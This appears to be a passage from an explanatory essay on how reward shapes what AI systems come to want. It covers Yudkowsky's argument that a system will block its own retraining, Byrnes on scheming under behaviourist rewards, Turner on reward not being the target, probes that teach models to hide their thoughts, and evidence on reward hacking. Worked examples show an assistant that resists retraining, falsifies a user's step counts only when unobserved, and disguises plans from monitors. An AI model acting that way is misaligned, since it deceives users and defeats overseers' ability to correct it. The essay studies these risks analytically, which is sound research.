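A different theory treats reward as the satisfaction of goals that people have acquired. In slides from 2026, de Font-Reaulx gives the examples of seeing one's children flourish, doing what is morally right and proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. This theory fits how people normally explain themselves, and it would make the mother's concern for her son part of her reward, not just a means to feeling relieved. But it has difficulty explaining where the goals came from. If she learned them, something must have guided that learning, and on this theory her goals are what guide learning.

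### A machine that edits its own goals

Yudkowsky's remaining argument doesn't depend on any theory of human psychology. He imagined a "flat" reinforcement system, which can simulate the future but has much less structure in its goals than a person has. It judges possible futures by the goals that reinforcement has given it so far. When it becomes able to change its own program, it considers the module through which reinforcement alters its goals. If it keeps the module, it will later have different goals and do less for its present ones. It therefore removes the module and, in his phrase, "flash-freezes itself".

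Suppose training has given an assistant the goal of having long conversations, and in a week its engineers will retrain it using reports of sleep. If it allows the retraining, it expects two hours of conversation a night for 7 nights and half an hour a night for the next 93, or 60.5 hours in all. If it blocks the retraining, it expects 200 hours over the same 100 nights, so blocking better serves its present goal. A more accurate world model would only make the assistant surer of these numbers, which is why Yudkowsky couldn't see how solving credit assignment would help.

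Hibbard replied that learning is fundamental to how brains work, not an optional module, because any mind that can't predict the world perfectly has to keep learning. He agreed that the machine would refuse changes that harmed its values, and he welcomed this because it would lock the machine into serving human happiness. His reply works if learning improves only the machine's predictions and skills, because a machine whose goal is already human happiness has good reason to get better at achieving it.

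It fails if learning also changes what the machine counts as happiness, as in Hibbard's 2004 design. A machine that judges the future by its current recogniser has a reason to stop engineers, or its own learning process, from correcting that recogniser. The flash-freeze argument is therefore a stronger objection to Hibbard's improved design than to the one he defended in 2002.

Omohundro later put the point more generally, and his site Self-Aware Systems lists "goal preservation" among the drives of rational systems. People don't usually try to keep their values from changing. Yudkowsky explained this by saying that we treat moral arguments as evidence about something outside ourselves, so we can see a change of mind as a correction. A machine that was uncertain about its goals in the same way could accept retraining as new information.

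The argument also assumes that the system cares about the goals it has learned rather than reward itself. A system that wanted only future reward would keep any learning process that increased its reward, though it might seize control of the reward instead. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce such a system, because reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming what it mainly values. If that is right, an assistant trained on thumbs-ups may come to want something nobody meant to reward, and a capable one would have a motive to keep that goal.

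## What a system trained on such rewards comes to want

A machine that blocks its own retraining must already have a goal to protect. That goal depends largely on the rewards the machine received in training. Some leading researchers want these rewards to come from measured results instead of people's opinions of an answer.

### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call prejudgement, where a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns from such judgements can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. A language tutor's reward might be exam results, and a health assistant's might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People's own reports also count if they describe the consequences,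 such as how tired someone feels after exercise.

By this standard, what the woman says the next morning about how she slept is better grounded than her thumbs-up at midnight. But Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales, visits and likes, so a grounded reward can still have little to do with anyone's wellbeing.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose among the signals. The network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number as the reward. The user states a broad goal, the network picks and combines measurements that fit it, and the network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user later is. They call this bi-level optimisation, in which the system learns to improve the measurements at the lower level, and the choice of measurements changes at the upper level to make the user more satisfied.

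Suppose the woman connects a watch to this kind of assistant and asks it to improve her fitness. At first the network puts 60% of the weight on steps and 20% each on sleep and heart rate. The assistant considers two plans. Their scores here are illustrative, and a positive score means an improvement.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
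| Long runs late at night | +3 | −2 | +1 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Short runs at lunchtime | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The assistant recommends the late runs. After two weeks she reports that she is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. The network shifts weight from steps to sleep, leaving sleep at 60% and steps at 20%, and the assistant switches to lunchtime runs. One rating has redirected a system that otherwise learns from thousands of readings a day. Silver and Sutton hope systems will work this way, with a little human feedback guiding a great deal of learning that uses none.

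They also consider it a safety feature. If a system pursues a badly chosen measurement, people will show concern, and the reward can change before much harm is done. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals or neglecting long-term wellbeing. They admit this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

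The upper level is still a report of satisfaction. Silver and Sutton write that the user's feedback can be viewed as the system's overall objective and the measurements as a means to it. A system with that objective can raise satisfaction by changing the person, which is the flaw that led Hibbard to abandon his 2001 design. Silver and Sutton's proposed world model would also predict the user's future conversation with the assistant, which would help the system give better advice but also help it find out what makes her say she is pleased.

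### Rules that apply only when someone is looking

Correcting the reward by trial and error works only for faults that people notice. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this limitation will eventually be disastrous. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a system's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Readings from a watch fit this definition, as do scores from an RLHF reward model, which depend on the text of an answer but not on how the system arrived at it.

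Such a reward can't distinguish an honest system from a dishonest one that nobody has caught. Suppose the fitness assistant can falsify the step count. Each falsification earns 1 point if the woman doesn't notice and loses 20 if she does. She notices half of the falsifications made while she is looking at the app, but only 1% of those made while she is asleep. The table gives the average reward per opportunity to falsify, if half the opportunities come at each of these times.

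| Policy | While she is looking | While she is asleep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falsify | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always falsify | −9.5 | +0.79 | −4.4 |
| Falsify only while she is asleep | 0 | +0.79 | +0.4 |

Punishment makes honesty earn more reward than constant cheating, but selective cheating earns more than either. Raising the penalty to 100 would make the assistant lose reward on average by falsifying at night, but it would still gain by cheating if it found an opportunity with a 0.1% chance of discovery. Training therefore rewards unconditional rule-following inconsistently, but it consistently rewards following the rule unless a breach will go unnoticed. Byrnes expects a capable system to learn the policy that includes this exception.

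Byrnes argues that being simpler is not enough to make a system learn "follow the rule", because existing algorithms already learn exceptions that increase reward. A program that plays *Pac-Man*, for example, can learn that touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. Simplicity can decide between two policies that get the same reward, but here the policy with exceptions gets more.

Engineers could also set traps, known as honeypots, in which cheating looks safe but isn't. Byrnes recommends them as a check, but doubts they would make a system stop wanting to cheat. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot leaves the gate open. A system that falls into a trap can likewise become better at recognising traps.

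Byrnes then makes a much bigger claim. He predicts that systems trained in this way will scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do something extremely harmful. His main example is a system that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and computing power. These would help with almost any goal. The copy could buy more computers for a system whose goal is to win video games, or run experiments for one whose goal is to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward.

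The first part of this argument is strong, and the table's conclusions hold as long as supervision is imperfect. The second part is more doubtful, because an assistant that learns to pad step counts at night might never connect that with copying itself. Byrnes describes a gradual progression from sycophancy to manipulation, and from failing to mention a problem to covering it up. In July 2025, after criticism from a reader, he gave this progression less emphasis, and he now grants that AI monitors might stop a system from getting very far along it. He still claims that the monitors will miss something, so the system would want to escape if it were sure of success. This is hard to test, because a system that wants to escape but never gets a safe opportunity behaves just like one that doesn't want to.

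### Why current assistants may be different

Byrnes's claim is about future systems that get their abilities overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning and can carry out a new plan successfully on the first attempt. He doesn't think it describes today's language models after RLHF.

One reason is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text. A model that has read thousands of conversations between coaches and clients can already imitate a decent coach fairly well. RLHF then makes limited adjustments to that behaviour. Byrnes agrees that pretraining supplies good behaviour, but thinks further reinforcement learning gradually wears it away. He is more worried about training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, because companies can push such training much further than RLHF.

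Some developers want to do without pretraining. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver founded the company to build a system that discovers everything through its own experience. They are investors announcing a plan, so their account is not evidence that it will work. But if it did, the system would not start with human habits that its rewards could preserve or corrupt.

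Short tasks offer another protection. Standard RLHF scores one answer at a time, so the system gains little from a plan that would take months to work. Byrnes thinks this limits the danger but may not remove it. Training for long-term wellbeing gives up some of this protection. An assistant rewarded for how well someone sleeps over a year has a reason to plan for the whole year and to prevent that person from switching it off before the year ends.

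### Wanting the reward and wanting what it rewarded

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained by reward need not want reward. He proposes a test in which someone who mainly wants reward would choose the brain's reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. For the fitness assistant, the choice would be between the watch recording a good night the woman didn't have and the woman having a good night the watch doesn't record.

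Turner reasons that when a network receives a reward, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations produced the action. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin is probably processing things like the position of the rubbish, so the reward strengthens that processing. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing a certain button also delivers reward. It has no history of acting for the sake of reward. If it has come to care about tidying, it won't press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would change it so that it no longer tidies.

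Training favours systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it equally favours anything that reliably goes along with reward. Evolution, for example, favoured creatures that left many descendants, yet it produced people who care about their friends and often use contraception. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising reward, but they assume that it tries everything often enough, which for a person would include trying every addictive drug.

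A human case supports Turner. Byrnes observes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. They have learned to value something else, and they alter their own rewards to protect it. This may not reassure whoever designs the rewards, since from their point of view the learner is no longer under control.

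Turner later specified that his argument concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, without planning through a model of the world. He also said he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, scores and scheming computers. Unlike the robot, which had to discover reward late, a language model can produce thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and the training can strengthen them.

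Others reject the claim more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. The planner that Silver and Sutton describe seems likely to be one of them. If a system uses a world model to predict reward and searches for the plan with the highest prediction, falsifying the watch's readings will score well as soon as the model captures how the watch works.

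Byrnes's argument doesn't require a system that cares about reward, so it would stand even if Turner were entirely right. An assistant that cares only about high step counts in the record also benefits from falsifying them while the woman sleeps. But Turner gives a reason to think that the order of events matters. An assistant that comes to care about her health before it finds a chance to cheat may not want to, whereas if a few undetected falsifications earn rewards first, those rewards will also have shaped what it wants.

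### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes asks why most people don't learn to rob their friends whenever they could get away with it. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and in return his wife would get a bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, and he thinks this is because he would know about the aliens, and thinking about them would hurt him as directly as stubbing a toe.

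Byrnes proposes that some human rewards respond to thoughts. Under what he calls Sympathy Reward, believing that a friend is suffering feels bad even if the friend is in another country. Under Approval Reward, a person feels good when someone she admires is impressed with her, and feels a weaker version of this when she imagines it. He thinks people imagine such approval thousands of times a day, and that this is much of what we call pride.

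A brain can't come with a ready-made detector for thoughts about friends abroad, so he needs to explain how such a reward could arise. He starts with spiders. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that reacts to the belief that a spider is behind the sofa. A learned detector can react to the belief. It trains on occasions when a spider is in view, picks up the patterns of thought that go with them, and then reacts to similar patterns when the spider is hidden. Without it, a person could stop her reaction to a spider by closing her eyes.

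Compassion would work in much the same way, with an extra safeguard. The detector learns only when another person is physically present. It keeps running when nobody is there, so the thought of an absent friend's distress still hurts. If it also kept learning, it would learn that nothing happens when one wrongs an absent friend, and the compassion would fade.

A reward of this kind would penalize the assistant when it formed the intention to be dishonest. Suppose a detector subtracts 2 points whenever the assistant plans to falsify the step count. Cheating while the woman sleeps is then worth 0.79 − 2 = −1.21, even though she will almost certainly never find out.

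Byrnes says that he lacks a complete answer, and that his argument against behaviourist rewards also applies to at least some rewards for thoughts. Curiosity, for example, rewards a system for encountering what it failed to predict. This reward isn't behaviourist, because it depends on the system's internal predictions, but it gives the system one more thing to pursue at people's expense. Approval Reward can make someone proud of acting honestly now, but it can also make him want to impress a friend tomorrow, and lying sometimes helps with that. The human example has limits as well, since people with ordinary social instincts have carried out coups and massacres.

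### Teaching a system to hide its thoughts

If a detector's output feeds into the reward, training rewards the system for evading the detector. Engineers can already train probes, simple programs that look for a particular pattern in a network's internal activity. Suppose they use one to penalise the pattern that goes with planning to falsify. The assistant can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by representing it with a different pattern. If the probe misses the disguised plan 70% of the time, falsifying at night is worth 0.79 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.19, so training will favour disguised cheating over honesty.

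Yudkowsky warned in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026) quotes him in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees that interpretability-in-the-loop training deserves its bad reputation, but defends some uses of it. Rejecting it outright would be hard to reconcile with his theory that the human brain does something similar.

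The damage could spread beyond the one assistant. Many researchers hope to examine finished systems for signs of scheming, which works only if those signs are still detectable. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the common worry that training on a system's internal activity will fail to make it honest and will also ruin the audit. The post still supports research on such methods, as distinct from their use by leading companies. It suggests that opponents of the research may fear those companies would adopt whatever it produced.

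How likely a system is to hide its thoughts probably varies from case to case. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to…*, a post on LessWrong, names two factors: how far the system can scramble the relevant pattern without damaging its own thinking, and how strongly the rest of its training pushes it towards that pattern. An assistant might easily disguise a plan to alter one number, since little else depends on that plan. It would have more trouble disguising its whole understanding of whether the woman is well, because it needs that understanding to give useful advice. This would favour using detectors that read broad concepts over ones that look for particular misdeeds, and removing the temptation, for instance by giving the assistant no way to edit the step count.

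### Good behaviour after the caregiver leaves

Children often keep to their parents' standards even when no parent is in the room. A simple reinforcement learner wouldn't, because it gradually drops behaviour that stops earning rewards. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a small simulation of how a learner might keep such standards.

The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches a green square. If the square is four steps away, the trip yields 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is present and −0.18 once she has gone. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square.

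A second learner also trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward at each step was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the internal model's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction takes over when she leaves. This learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

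A learner with an internal reward could also keep learning without its caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than those that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than those that still received the caregiver's rewards. An internal reward may transfer to new places more easily than a policy because it only has to recognise a good result, while a policy has to find the whole route.

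In the most interesting test for human values, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player got through. After 2,400 rounds the caregiver left. The learner with the internal reward kept moving boulders out of the way, even in grids it had never seen, while the ordinary learner stopped helping.

Internalisation failed when it was incomplete. With a twelfth of the usual training data, the internal model became inconsistent, and the learner found loops it could walk for ever-higher internal reward while reaching the green square less and less often. This is overoptimisation again, with the learner's internal reward as the proxy. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that if the caregiver gave her reward when the boulder moved, the learner would treat moving boulders as the goal. It would then be confusing means with ends, which can also ruin an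 ordinary reward model.

This is encouraging evidence that behaviour can outlast supervision, but it only partly answers Byrnes. The caregiver in the simulation saw everything and never made a mistake, so the learner could not gain by fooling her. If she had sometimes rewarded a result that only looked right, the internal model would have learned to reward that too. The model also judges only situations and actions, which makes it behaviourist in Byrnes's sense. In both proposals, the part that judges stops learning when there is nobody to learn from. That may be the more useful idea for engineers, who usually let a system's judgement keep adjusting to whatever gets rewarded.

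### Evidence on reward-seeking

By 2025 it was clear that language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would take shortcuts to a high score. Some wrote programs that returned a test's expected outputs without solving the problem. Byrnes mentions that OpenAI's o3 often lied, but he doesn't count this as scheming because the lies were so obvious that the company would know how to train them away.

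These shortcuts exploit the difference between a test and the task it stands for, which a system can do without wanting the score for its own sake. A student who memorises the answers may want the grade, the job it leads to, or just to finish early. There has been much less evidence of systems pursuing the reward itself. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, starting with sycophancy, then gave it the chance to rewrite the program that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials.

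Some behaviour would be harder to classify. Suppose agents taking a test of their hacking skills abandoned the assigned task and broke into an outsider's systems to find out how the test was scoring them. That would go well beyond memorising a test, but we still couldn't tell whether they wanted a high score or wanted to complete the task and were unsure what counted as completing it. Even written reasoning about "getting the reward" wouldn't settle this, because a model may use the phrase to mean doing well.

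The record of real cases is also biased, because it includes only misconduct that somebody noticed. Byrnes predicts that the most capable systems will misbehave where nobody looks, so a shortage of subtle cases only weakly counts against his prediction, and obvious cheating only weakly supports it.

If a system that aims at people's wellbeing took an interest in its scorer, it would be studying the person it is meant to help. A programming agent that wants to know how it will be judged can inspect the tests. To learn the same thing, an assistant whose reward comes from what the woman says at breakfast about her sleep would study her, including what she notices, what she forgets, and what puts her in the mood to give a high rating.
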